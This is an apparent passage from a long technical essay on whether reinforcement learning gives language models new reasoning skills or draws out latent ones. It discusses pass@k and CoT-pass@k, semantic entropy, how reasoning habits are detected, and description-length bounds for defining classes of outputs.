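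A geometry problem that Cai and colleagues use as an example fits the idea that RL changes how a model approaches a problem. The base model's response starts with the need to understand the properties of medians and reaches the wrong answer, 32/3. The responses of the fully trained model and the rank-1 model both open with "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me" and reach the correct answer, 8. Cai and colleagues also mention that changing a small number of tokens in the chain of reasoning gives performance comparable to the fully trained model's. If a few tokens are enough, then the base model can do most of the reasoning itself once something leads it to the right approach.

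A few inserted tokens can include the decisive step of a solution. Success with inserted tokens therefore shows that the base model already had the skill only if those tokens don't depend on the solution, such as "wait" or "let me check". Otherwise the tokens may supply what the model lacks, as a French dictionary in the prompt would.

A rank-1 update can also hold more information than its name suggests. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the full update has about 17 million numbers, and its largest rank-1 piece has about 8,000. At two bytes per number, the rank-1 pieces for 250 such matrices take up about 4 megabytes, roughly the text of seven novels. That is a tiny part of the network, but it is enough to store content the base model lacked. So the finding shows that the change is simple in form, but not whether its content was already in the base model.

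Cai and colleagues' results on the course of training may be stronger evidence. They found that the largest piece moves in a nearly straight line during training, so they could extrapolate from early checkpoints. With DAPO on Qwen3-8B, the model averaged 46.3% after 40% of the training. Extrapolating without further training gave 53.3%, against 53.4% for the full run. With GRPO, extrapolation gave 49.4%, against 51.5% for the full run. (They chose how far to extrapolate by using test accuracy on MATH-500, which is one of the six benchmarks.) If RL had kept building new skills on top of those it had just taught, as the reply to the calculator argument suggests it could, one would expect later training to change direction in ways that the early checkpoints don't predict, and it mostly didn't. But these runs were on mathematics, in which the base model had a great deal of practice, so they provide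 little evidence about puzzles that the base model never solves.

### Finding the point of breakdown

We can easily tell when the calculator's output is not a product of its learned algorithm, because we know what a calculator should do. Nobody has such a description for a large language model. The network runs the same kind of arithmetic for every token, and nothing in it shows which outputs are not products of the algorithm. We have to decide what the algorithm is before we can say that it has broken down, and a person who thinks that RL only elicits latent behavior can always describe the algorithm broadly enough to include what RL produced.

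In practice, researchers set a cutoff on the success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses two. It treats success on a task as statistically impossible below a very small ε. Above δ, it credits the model with a stable capability rather than "lucky guesses" and takes this as a sign that the model has the internal features the task requires. Tasks between the two cutoffs form the frontier of learning. This sorts tasks sensibly, but the cutoffs are stipulated, and a success rate alone doesn't show which internal features a model has. Kevin, for example, can score 100% on vases he has memorized. Changing δ can also move a base model with s = 0.02 from between the cutoffs to above both without changing its computation.

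Harding and Sharadin's test, which changes the question, works better because it can separate luck from calculation even when successes are rare. Suppose a problem's answer is 204, and the base model gives it in 1% of attempts. Now suppose the numbers in the problem are changed so that the answer becomes 217. If the model was calculating when it got 204, about 1% of its answers should now be 217, and 204 should become less common. If the model just tends to guess 204, it should still give that answer about 1% of the time.

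But the test needs more samples as the behavior becomes rarer. Seeing about ten successes on each version of the problem takes 1,000 samples at a rate of 1%, and a million at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The test is therefore least practical for rare behaviors, which are the ones people argue about most. It also can't distinguish between computations that always give the same outputs, as Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. They say that finding out what a model's output is directed at may require looking inside the network and intervening on its representations.

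No one has yet used such methods to locate the point of breakdown. Cai and colleagues measured what RL changed, not whether a particular rare output came from the base model's learned algorithm. A method for determining that would need to be tested on networks where the answer is known. Greenblatt and colleagues' toy task could be used for this, since its 32 functions are simple and the networks are small enough to train from scratch. One could train some networks on all the functions, with half hidden behind a password, train others only on the other half, and see whether the method can tell the hidden functions from the missing ones.

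## How researchers draw the class

A class probability depends on the rule for deciding which outputs belong to the class. One such rule is the RLVR verifier, which works well for code, where Yue and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to pass all the unit tests by guessing. Other rules group outputs by meaning, detect signs of a reasoning habit, or have a model or a person compare each output with a written description. Each rule misclassifies outputs in its own way, and two rules can classify the same output differently.

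### Checking the final answer

For mathematics, a verifier that compares final answers is consistent and takes little compute, but it accepts any solution that ends in the right number, even if the reasoning is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prints several such solutions that Qwen2.5-32B wrote for AIME 2024 problems. One problem asks for the greatest number that is smaller than the squared diagonal BD² of every rhombus whose corners lie on a given hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The answer is 480. The model wrongly claimed that the rhombus had to be a square, and a square on this hyperbola has a BD² of 960. It then put a corner of the square in the wrong place, which halved the result to 480.

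Another problem involves coloring the corners of an octagon red or blue. The model split it into five cases and counted 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46 colorings. The correct counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22. The model's last three counts are wrong, but both lists add up to 115, so its final answer was right. This could be a coincidence. The problem was public before Qwen2.5 came out, so the model could also have seen the answer during pretraining and produced working that fit it.

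Wen and colleagues propose CoT-pass@k to exclude such solutions. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The formula is the same as for pass@k, but a sample counts only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. In the earlier example, 5 right answers in 256 samples gave a pass@64 of 77%. If only one of those five has correct reasoning, CoT-pass@64 is 25%.

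Checking this much reasoning by hand would take too long, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, check each solution three times. They report results under three standards, which require a solution to pass at least one check, most checks, or all three. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-32B, on five benchmarks.

Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with DAPO-32B as k grew and in some cases overtook it, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Under CoT-pass@k, DAPO-32B stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems were published after the base model's training cutoff. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, the two models differed little because the base model soon found sound solutions too. On Minerva, RL brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute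 this to the benchmark's physics problems and free-form answers, since DAPO-32B had trained only on math problems with integer answers.

On the AIME problems, whether the base model catches up depends on whether the class includes all right answers or only those with sound reasoning. But the judge may have widened the gap. Its instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, and DAPO-32B writes much longer solutions than its base model, so the judge could reject a base-model solution that is short but valid. Wrongly accepting flawed solutions matters most at large k. If the base model writes 50 flawed solutions with the right answer, and the judge accepts each with a probability of 5%, there is a 92% chance that it accepts at least one. Wen and colleagues point out that with three independent checks, the chance that a flawed solution passes all of them is the cube of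 its chance of passing one. But three checks of the same text by the same model probably share many mistakes.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by hand. They took the hardest questions each model solved, those it got right in less than 5% of attempts, and read every solution that ended in the right answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess, which were those Qwen2.5-7B got right occasionally, but less than 5% of the time, when it answered many times without any reasoning. This left 18 of the 30 problems. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a valid solution for 5 of 6 and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6, after leaving out one unclear case for the base model.

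Six problems are too few to show which model is better, but they show that the base model's rare successes were not all luck. This finding doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' result, because Yue and colleagues checked smaller models that a different group had trained.

The standard for valid reasoning also varies. Yue and colleagues print a solution by Qwen2.5-7B as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After two failed attempts, the model sets up the right equation but makes two addition errors, getting 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one sum from the other, so it reaches the correct answer, 73. Wen and colleagues told their judge to look for calculation errors, so it should reject this solution, though a teacher might well give it most of the marks.

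Lucky guesses also affect training, because RLVR rewards them too. Wen and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training still favors sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 2% of a model's solutions are sound, and 90% of the sound solutions and 5% of the flawed ones reach the right answer. A sound solution is then 18 times as likely to earn a reward, so the share of sound solutions should grow. But flawed solutions are so common that they make up 73% of the rewarded ones. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model's accuracy on the easier training questions approached 100% after 180 steps, though a substantial fraction of its right answers still came from flawed reasoning.

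### Grouping answers by meaning

A final-answer check requires a known answer in a fixed form. For open questions, researchers can instead group a model's answers by what they mean. This is the basis of semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to a question differ in meaning, which researchers use to find questions where the model may be making things up. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, and Farquhar and colleagues published a journal version in 2024. It has three steps:

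1. Sample several answers to the same question. Fewer than 20 are often enough.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A separate model, trained for natural language inference, reads a pair of answers and classifies the relation as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The program runs it in both directions and treats the answers as equivalent only if both results are entailment.
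3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy of the group totals.

Suppose a model can give four answers when asked to name the largest planet. Their probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.40 for "Jupiter", 0.24 for "It's Jupiter", 0.16 for "The largest is Jupiter" and 0.20 for "Saturn". The entropy over the four texts is 1.32 nats. The entropy over the two meanings, Jupiter at 0.80 and Saturn at 0.20, is 0.50 nats. The difference comes from the three ways of wording the Jupiter answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), which trains small classifiers to predict semantic entropy from a network's internal activity, makes the same distinction between uncertainty about meaning and uncertainty about phrasing.

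The inference model's output determines which answers are grouped together, so its errors become errors in the class. *Semantic Uncertainty* reports that, on 300 hand-labeled pairs of answers, the model matched the human labels for 92.7% of pairs from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% from CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. These are good scores, but grouping 20 answers can require up to 190 comparisons, and at an error rate of 7.3% about 14 of the 190 would be wrong. The program also assigns answers to groups one at a time, so if the inference model matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, the groups can depend on which answer comes first.

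The two-way test can also be too strict. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two accurate descriptions of heating ice that fail the test because they present the information in a different order. It proposes converting each answer into a vector and measuring the average similarity between the vectors. This handles small differences in wording better, but it doesn't sort the answers into groups, so there is no class whose probability one could add up. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also uses vectors, but it sorts them into groups and adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, as before.

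None of these methods is clearly better than the others at drawing the groups. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the groups from three of them with a human rater's groups. Two used the two-way test, one with a large language model as the judge and one with a smaller inference model, and the third grouped vectors. Their scores on several measures of agreement, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.60 to 0.89, and no method scored highest on every measure.

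Semantic entropy works best on short answers. With long ones, adding up the probabilities of the sampled texts can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a model writes 20 solutions of about 500 tokens each. Nineteen reach the same conclusion, each with a surprisal of 255 nats, and one reaches a different conclusion with a surprisal of 245 nats. That one is e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as each of the others, so after normalizing it gets 99.9% of the total. But 19 of the 20 samples agree, so the best estimate of their conclusion's probability is 95%. More probable texts are already sampled more often, so with long texts researchers should count the samples that reach each conclusion and ignore the probabilities of the individual texts.

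For questions about latency, researchers also have to choose which parts of the texts to compare. If they compare only conclusions, the class again includes lucky guesses. If they compare whole solutions, two valid proofs that use different methods may end up in different classes, because neither implies the steps of the other.

### Several wordings of one answer

A version of this problem arose in multiple-choice tests before reasoning models existed. Researchers commonly computed the probability of each answer option after the question and took the most probable one as the model's choice. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different wordings of the same answer split its probability. A model that favors a computer as the answer will give some of the probability to "PC", which the test doesn't count if only "computer" is on the list.

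*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes a question for which the model chooses "puddle" when the correct option is "whirlpool bath". Suppose that "puddle" has a probability of 0.08 and "whirlpool bath" 0.05, while "hot tub" and "jacuzzi", which aren't on the list, have 0.20 together. The class of answers that mean a whirlpool bath then has a probability of 0.25, about three times that of "puddle", but the test marks the model wrong. Judging a solution by the probability of one text is the same mistake, with a class of 10^107 members instead of a handful.

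Holtzman and colleagues divided each option's probability after the question by its probability in that kind of test without the question, rather than trying to list synonyms. If the question raises "puddle" from 0.04 to 0.08 and "whirlpool bath" from 0.005 to 0.05, the method picks "whirlpool bath", because its probability rose tenfold and that of "puddle" only doubled. This corrects for rare wordings without measuring the class itself. It can overcorrect, since an option that is very improbable without the question needs only a little probability after it to win.

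*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* measures the competition by adding up the probabilities of every option's synonyms, not counting the options themselves. It also shows that the competition can't change the result if all texts outside the list together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. If a prompt gets the model to put 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.40 on "puddle", the remaining 0.05 can't reverse the order, even if it all belongs to synonyms of "puddle". As the title suggests, though, prompting a model to put more probability on the listed options doesn't always make it more accurate.

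### Looking for a reasoning habit

Some claims about RL concern how a model works on a problem, such as whether it checks its steps or gives up on a failing approach. For these claims, the class is all outputs that show the behavior, whether or not the answer is right.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four habits: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backward from the goal. Their main test was Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They gave two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same RL training. Both started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labeled the habits in the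 models' outputs, and Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama before RL began.

Gandhi and colleagues then gave Llama the habits before RL by fine-tuning it on example solutions from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After this, RL brought Llama to Qwen's level. The fine-tuning worked equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the habits. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30 to 35%. This experiment supports treating the habits as a useful class, because adding them changed what RL achieved.

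It is hard to recognize a habit from the words alone. In 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model trained by RL directly from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, had begun to stop mid-solution and reconsider its work, and called this an "aha moment". Other projects soon saw the same with small models. In *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues questioned whether RL had taught the models to do this, since the base models in these projects already wrote phrases that signal reconsidering. They then tested DeepSeek-V3-Base itself for *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). On 500 math questions, it produced a fair number of self-reflections before any RL, including "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

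If the class is outputs that use reflective language, the behavior was already in the base model. Liu and colleagues left "wait" and "try again" off their keyword list because these often appear without any reflection, and kept phrases such as "double-check" and "re-examine". Even so, one response matched because it told the reader to increase k "and check again", an ordinary step in trying numbers in order. Common phrases also differ between model families. Llama models often wrote "think again", while the DeepSeek models never wrote "re-evaluate". A keyword list made for one family can therefore miss reflective language in another.

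A model may write that it is checking its work without actually checking it. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero had shown self-reflection, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without it. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, describes cases from its own DAPO training in which a model reached a correct result and then changed it during a redundant self-reflection.

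A model can also check its work without writing that it is doing so. During RL, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model at first wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another, without comment, until it found the right one. A researcher counting the comments would conclude that RL had removed the checking. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions another replication in which a model corrected itself in complex ways but never used phrases like "wait, wait".

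Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, measured how far the word and the ability come apart. They counted "wait" in the outputs of many open models on MATH500 and compared each model with the one it started from:

| Model | Training | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 10.8% | 91.4% | 0 | under 0.01 |
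| Mistral-Small-24B (SimpleRL-Zoo) | RL | 21.4% | 75.8% | 0 | under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | RL | 71.2% | 79.0% | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-3-7B RL-Zero | RL | 52.3% | 84.9% | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitating reasoning texts | 35.8% | 89.5% | under 0.01 | 3.25 |

The first row somewhat overstates the gain, because the base model did badly with that test's prompt format. Still, across 18 RL runs that started from models without the word "wait", accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, while the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them. RL could make the word much more common in models that already used it often, such as OLMo-3.

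In another experiment, Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 solutions with sentences that began with "Wait". After 400 steps of their own RL, the word no longer appeared in about three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. So a count of the word can go up, go down or stay at zero while the model gets better at mathematics, which makes it risky to rely on such counts. *SRPO* (2025), for example, reports that phrases of reflection and correction became more frequent during RL, and concludes from this that the model develops an ability to verify its own work.

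General-Reasoner is the one exception among the 18 runs. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and after RL the rate was more than 100 times as high. Kou and colleagues suggest that the word was "latent" in the base model, perhaps because its pretraining data included reasoning texts. They call it latent because of this possible origin, which they can't confirm without the training data. The base model's rate alone wouldn't show whether the word was latent, since one occurrence could be chance.

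Kou and colleagues also tested whether the model writes "wait" in response to mistakes. They took correct partial solutions, made copies with one arithmetic error added, had the model continue both, and checked whether "wait" appeared within two sentences. Before RL, OLMo-3 wrote it after 47.1% of the texts with an error and 19.9% of those without. After RL, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word had become a better sign of an error, but the model also used it more often when nothing was wrong. This test comes much closer to measuring checking than a word count does, but it misses silent checking and doesn't show whether the model went on to fix the error.

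### Judging against a written description

Keyword lists miss habits that a model expresses in unexpected words, so many researchers write a description of the class and have a model or a person decide which responses fit it. For example, Liu and colleagues instruct GPT-4o-mini to sort responses into three categories: irrelevant or incoherent responses, attempts without self-reflection, and responses with self-reflection "at any level". A response that revisits the solution or considers another approach belongs in the last category.

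A model that judges responses by their meaning still makes mistakes. One model was asked for the greatest multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500. It tried 496, found that it wasn't a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492. GPT-4o-mini labeled this as self-reflection, but Liu and colleagues consider it an ordinary search. They therefore counted only responses that both GPT-4o-mini and the keyword list had flagged. This removes many false alarms, but it also excludes reflection phrased in words that aren't on the list, which the judge was meant to catch.

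The description also varies between studies. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) uses Gandhi and colleagues' habits but replaces working backward, which wasn't relevant to its tasks, with enumeration (going through all the cases). *Critique-GRPO* (2025) has six habits, including summarizing progress, and counts each at most once per response. Gandhi and colleagues report an average number of instances, so a response that sets five subgoals adds five to their count but only one to the count in *Critique-GRPO*. The claim that RL doubled subgoal setting could therefore be true under one description and false under the other.

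A judge's errors can reverse a result. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3, some from before RL and some from after it, without telling them which were which. The experts looked for revisions, where the model goes back and changes something. By their labels, the share of revisions rose from 1.3% before RL to 15.9% after it. By one model judge's labels of the same sentences, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. By a second model judge's labels, it rose from 1.5% to 12.9%, the same direction the experts found.

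On individual sentences, the judge that got the trend wrong agreed with the experts almost as well as the second judge did, scoring 0.64 against 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the base model's sentences that had no revision. When only 1.3% of sentences belong to the class, nearly everything such a judge flags is a false alarm, so it can make a rare behavior look latent in a base model when it is practically absent. Experts also make mistakes, and because these experts settled their labels through discussion, nobody knows how often they would have disagreed working alone. With only 60 sentences, the percentages are rough.

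### An invented example with three verdicts

Suppose a teacher writes a geometry problem to give students practice with inversion, a technique that can turn circles into straight lines. After RL, a model solves the problem almost every time, usually by inversion. Three researchers want to know whether this ability was latent in the base model, so they draw 1,000 samples from it. Forty have the right answer, and six of those contain a valid derivation, all by long coordinate calculations. None of the 1,000 uses inversion.

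| Class | Samples in the class | Estimated class probability | Chance of at least one in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40 | 4% | 98% |
| Right answer with a valid derivation | 6 | 0.6% | 45% |
| Solution by inversion | 0 | No success observed | Unknown |

The researcher who counts right answers concludes that the ability was latent and that RL made it reliable. The one who counts valid derivations finds that the base model could solve the problem, but so rarely that most runs of 100 attempts would contain no valid derivation. If the judge wrongly accepts one in ten of the 34 flawed solutions, this count rises from 6 to about 9. The researcher who counts solutions by inversion finds none and concludes that RL taught the model something new.

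## What stops a class from being drawn to fit the verdict

The three researchers disagree only about which outputs to count, and each could choose a narrower or broader class. The smallest class that contains the trained model's solution contains only that text, which the base model has practically no chance of writing. The largest class contains every text, so the base model always writes a member of it. The behavior is therefore absent if the researchers use the smallest class and present if they use the largest, and these are the same two readings that class probability should have replaced.

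A researcher can get nearly any verdict by choosing which texts to include in a class, because adding a text never lowers the class's probability. If the researcher starts with one 500-token solution and adds other texts of similar length and probability one at a time, the class's probability rises in steps of about 10^-109. The researcher can therefore stop at 2%, or almost any other value, to within a hundred decimal places.

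Nobody would accept that class, because it is a list of some 10^107 texts with nothing in common. But ordinary descriptions also let someone fit the class to the verdict, on a smaller scale. "Solves the problem by inversion", "solves it with some transformation of the plane" and "solves it by a valid method" are all reasonable descriptions of what the trained model did. Each class contains the one before it, so the base model's success rate cannot fall as the class gets wider.

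### Remarkable coin tosses

This problem arose in probability theory long before language models. Vitányi, in *Randomness*, imagines a bet on a coin that lands heads 100 times in a row. You object that the coin can't be fair. The coin's owner replies that every sequence of 100 tosses has the same probability, 2^-100 or about 8 × 10^-31, and that one of them had to come up. The arithmetic is correct, but hardly anyone would keep betting.

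In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained that some outcomes seem extraordinary because of how people sort outcomes into classes. People divide sequences into regular and irregular ones, and a regular one seems extraordinary because irregular ones are far more numerous. Laplace also describes an urn of a million numbered balls. Drawing number 475,813 seems ordinary because nobody puts that number in a class of its own. If the urn instead holds one white ball and 999,999 black ones, drawing the white one seems extraordinary, although it has the same probability.

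Laplace gives the example of letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". We conclude that somebody arranged them, but only because the word is already in use. If it belonged to no language, we would have no reason to think so. Fourteen letters drawn at random spell this word with a probability of 1 in 6 × 10^19. If we assume, for illustration, that a person laying out a word would choose this one once in a million times, a person is about 60 trillion times as likely as chance to produce it.

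Statisticians also need a rule for when a small probability counts against a hypothesis. The traditional rule is Cournot's principle, that an event with a very small probability will not happen. This is false if taken literally, since every sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of 2^-100. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, distinguish a strong form of the principle, which applies only to an event chosen before a single trial. They also report Émile Borel's limits for a negligible probability, which were 10^-6 on the human scale, 10^-15 on the terrestrial scale and 10^-50 on the cosmic scale. The probability of the 500-token solution is far below the cosmic limit, but a model that writes it doesn't violate the strong form, because nobody named the text in advance.

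Naming events in advance doesn't help if someone names too many. Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 book on the foundations of probability contains a version of Cournot's principle that implicitly requires a prespecified event, as Vovk (2026) points out in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. Kolmogorov added that a person can be practically certain of each of many assertions without being practically certain that all of them are true. In a lottery with a million tickets, for example, you can be practically certain that any given ticket will lose, even though one of them will win.

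Requiring someone to name the event beforehand seems too strict. In *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, Shen (2009) asks the reader to imagine 1,000 tosses that look random until somebody notices that the results of every third toss alternate between heads and tails. Nobody had thought of this pattern, but most people would stop believing the coin was fair. Shen explains that the pattern is so simple that someone could have thought of it beforehand. He also notes that if "simple" is defined strictly enough, all the simple, improbable events together are still improbable, so one can name the whole collection in advance.

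### Charging for the description

We can measure the simplicity of a class of texts C by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(C). This is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the class, for example by printing a rule that decides which texts belong to it.

The programs must come from a prefix-free language, in which no complete program is the beginning of another. According to *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020), Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin independently introduced this version of complexity. Suppose you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit. Each program of length L comes up with probability 2^-L, and two different programs can't both come up, because one would have to be the beginning of the other. The probabilities of all programs therefore add up to at most 1, so the sum of 2^-K(C) over all classes that have a description is also at most 1.

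Now let P be the distribution of the outputs, and say that a class is surprising at level m if its probability is at most 2^(-K(C)-m). A class with a long description has to be much less probable than a class with a short one to reach the same level. The chance that an output falls in any class that is surprising at level m is at most 2^-m, and the proof takes two lines, with the sums running over all such classes:

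P(output falls in at least one) ≤ Σ P(C) ≤ Σ 2^(-K(C)-m)

= 2^-m × Σ 2^-K(C) ≤ 2^-m.

The first step holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) uses the same kind of proof for random sequences.

A bet gives some intuition for the result. Suppose a gambler has one dollar and stakes 2^-K(C) of it on each class C, at fair odds. The stakes add up to at most a dollar. If the output falls in a class that is surprising at level m, that bet pays at least 2^m dollars. Bienvenu and Shen (2009) explain in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* that the chance of multiplying your money by at least some factor in a fair game is at most one divided by that factor, so the chance that the output falls in such a class is at most 2^-m.

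Suppose the language can express "all heads" in 20 bits. The probability of 100 heads is 2^-100, or 2^(-20-80), so the class is surprising at level 80. A fair coin would produce something this surprising with a probability of at most 2^-80, or about 8 × 10^-25, so the coin's owner is wrong about 100 heads. The owner is right about an irregular sequence, because most such sequences have no description much shorter than the list of the 100 tosses itself. Their level is around zero or below, and the bound gives no reason to doubt the coin. At most about one sequence in a thousand has a description ten bits shorter than its length.

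Subtracting the length of a class's description accounts for hindsight, as a real case shows. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (Gurevich and Passmore, 2011) discusses Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic county clerk in New Jersey whose drawings gave Democrats the top line on the ballot 40 times out of 41. If each drawing had been an even chance, the class "at most one drawing went the other way" would contain 42 of the 2^41 possible sequences, for a probability of about 2^-35.6. Subtracting 20 bits for the description leaves a level of 15.6, or about one chance in 50,000. That is weaker evidence than the raw figure of one in 52 billion, but it is still strong, even though nobody named the class before the drawings.

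Martin-Löf (1966), in *The Definition of Random Sequences*, reached a similar result using statistical tests. A test gives a set of sequences to reject at each significance level 2^-m. The set for a stricter level lies inside the set for a looser one, and each set contains at most a fraction 2^-m of the sequences of any given length. He proved that one universal test does nearly as well as every other test that a program can carry out. Whatever another test rejects at level m + c, the universal test rejects at level m, where c depends on the other test but not on the sequence. To construct the universal test, he numbered all the tests and combined them so that it rejects at level m whatever any test i rejects at level m + i. Tests later in the list must therefore meet a stricter level, just as a class with a longer description carries a larger penalty.

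Martin-Löf extended the result from fair coins to any distribution that a program can compute, including a language model's. The table shows the bound for the invented geometry problem, assuming that programs can call the base model. The description lengths in the other four rows and the probability for inversion are also invented.

| Class | Description (bits) | Probability under the base model | Level m |
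|---|---|---|---|
| One 500-token solution that the base model wrote | about 361 | 2^-361 | about 0 |
| Solutions by inversion | 30 | 2^-50 | 20 |
| Right answers with a valid derivation | 25 | 0.6% | −18 |
| Right answers | 20 | 4% | −15 |
| All texts | 5 | 100% | −5 |

The solution's negative log-probability is 250 nats, or 361 bits. A program that uses the base model as a codebook can rebuild the text from about that many bits, so the length of the text's description roughly cancels its improbability. The text is very unlikely to have a much shorter description, because the bound also applies to classes of one text each. The class of all texts has a short description, but its probability is 1. Once description length is counted, neither the class of this one text nor the class of all texts is surprising, so neither gives a reason to say that the output didn't come from the base model.

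Inversion reaches level 20. If these numbers were right, a sample from the base model would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of falling in this class or any other class at least as surprising. The chance that at least one of 8,192 samples did so would be at most 0.8%. The 30-bit penalty accounts for the researcher having thought of inversion only after reading the trained model's solutions. If the trained model regularly solves the problem by inversion, RL has made it do something easy to describe that the base model practically never does.

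A high score doesn't show that RL taught the model any mathematics. Suppose RL had led the model to write every solution without the letter *e*. The class of solutions without an *e* also has a short description and a tiny probability under the base model, so it would score very high. The bound limits how narrowly a researcher can draw a class around one output, but a class that satisfies it may not be a skill.

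The bound also guards only against classes that are too narrow, but a researcher who wants the verdict "latent" will draw the class too wide. For example, "any text that ends in a number" has a high probability, and its description is so short that the penalty for description length doesn't rule it out.

### Whose descriptions count as short

No program can compute K(C) for every class, which is one reason Gurevich and Passmore don't use it for cases like Caputo's. The bound remains useful, though, because its proof requires only that the lengths come from a prefix-free language. A researcher can fix any such language and use the shortest description found so far. If a shorter one exists, the researcher has underestimated how surprising the class is.

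The choice of language is a more serious problem. Under the invariance theorem, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any object by at most a constant, which is the same for all objects. The constant makes no difference in theorems about infinitely long sequences, but a constant of 40 bits changes the bound for a single class by a factor of about a trillion. A researcher could even design a language in which a one-bit command stands for the trained model's exact solution, and the one-text class would then be surprising at level 360. Shen concedes that, strictly speaking, we cannot say that one event is simpler than another.

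Gurevich and Passmore try to restrict the vocabulary used to describe events. In one of their examples, John runs a state lottery with more than 10 million tickets, and his wife Donna wins with one of her three. A general-purpose programming language contains nothing about John, so Donna's win probably takes as long to describe as a stranger's. They therefore use a small logical language that has a name for John and words for his close relatives and close friends, so "the winner is a close relative or friend of John" is short. They advise keeping the vocabulary natural and frugal, since in a rich one too many events have short descriptions. The researcher still has to choose the vocabulary, but many problems can share one, so it is harder to tailor to a single result than a class is.

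The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that simplicity can't settle which vocabulary is natural. He defined "grue" to apply to things that people examine before a certain future date and find green, and to other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been grue as well as green, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. "Grue" looks contrived because its definition mentions a date, but people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

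Someone could do the same with solutions to the geometry problem by calling a solution "invordinate" if it is longer than 1,000 tokens and uses inversion, or shorter and uses coordinates. If the base model writes short solutions with coordinates and the trained model writes long ones with inversion, both write invordinate solutions, and RL has only made them more frequent. The definition seems gerrymandered, but it is longer than "uses inversion" only because English has a word for inversion. In a language with words for "invordinate" and its mirror image, "uses inversion" would need the longer definition.

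Goodman's own answer was to prefer words that people have used successfully in earlier predictions, which he called entrenched. This is close to Laplace's point about "Constantinople", and it works fairly well for mathematics, where people sorted proofs by method long before anyone trained a language model. But it favors behaviors people have already named. If RL led a model to a method that no mathematician had used, no entrenched word would describe it.

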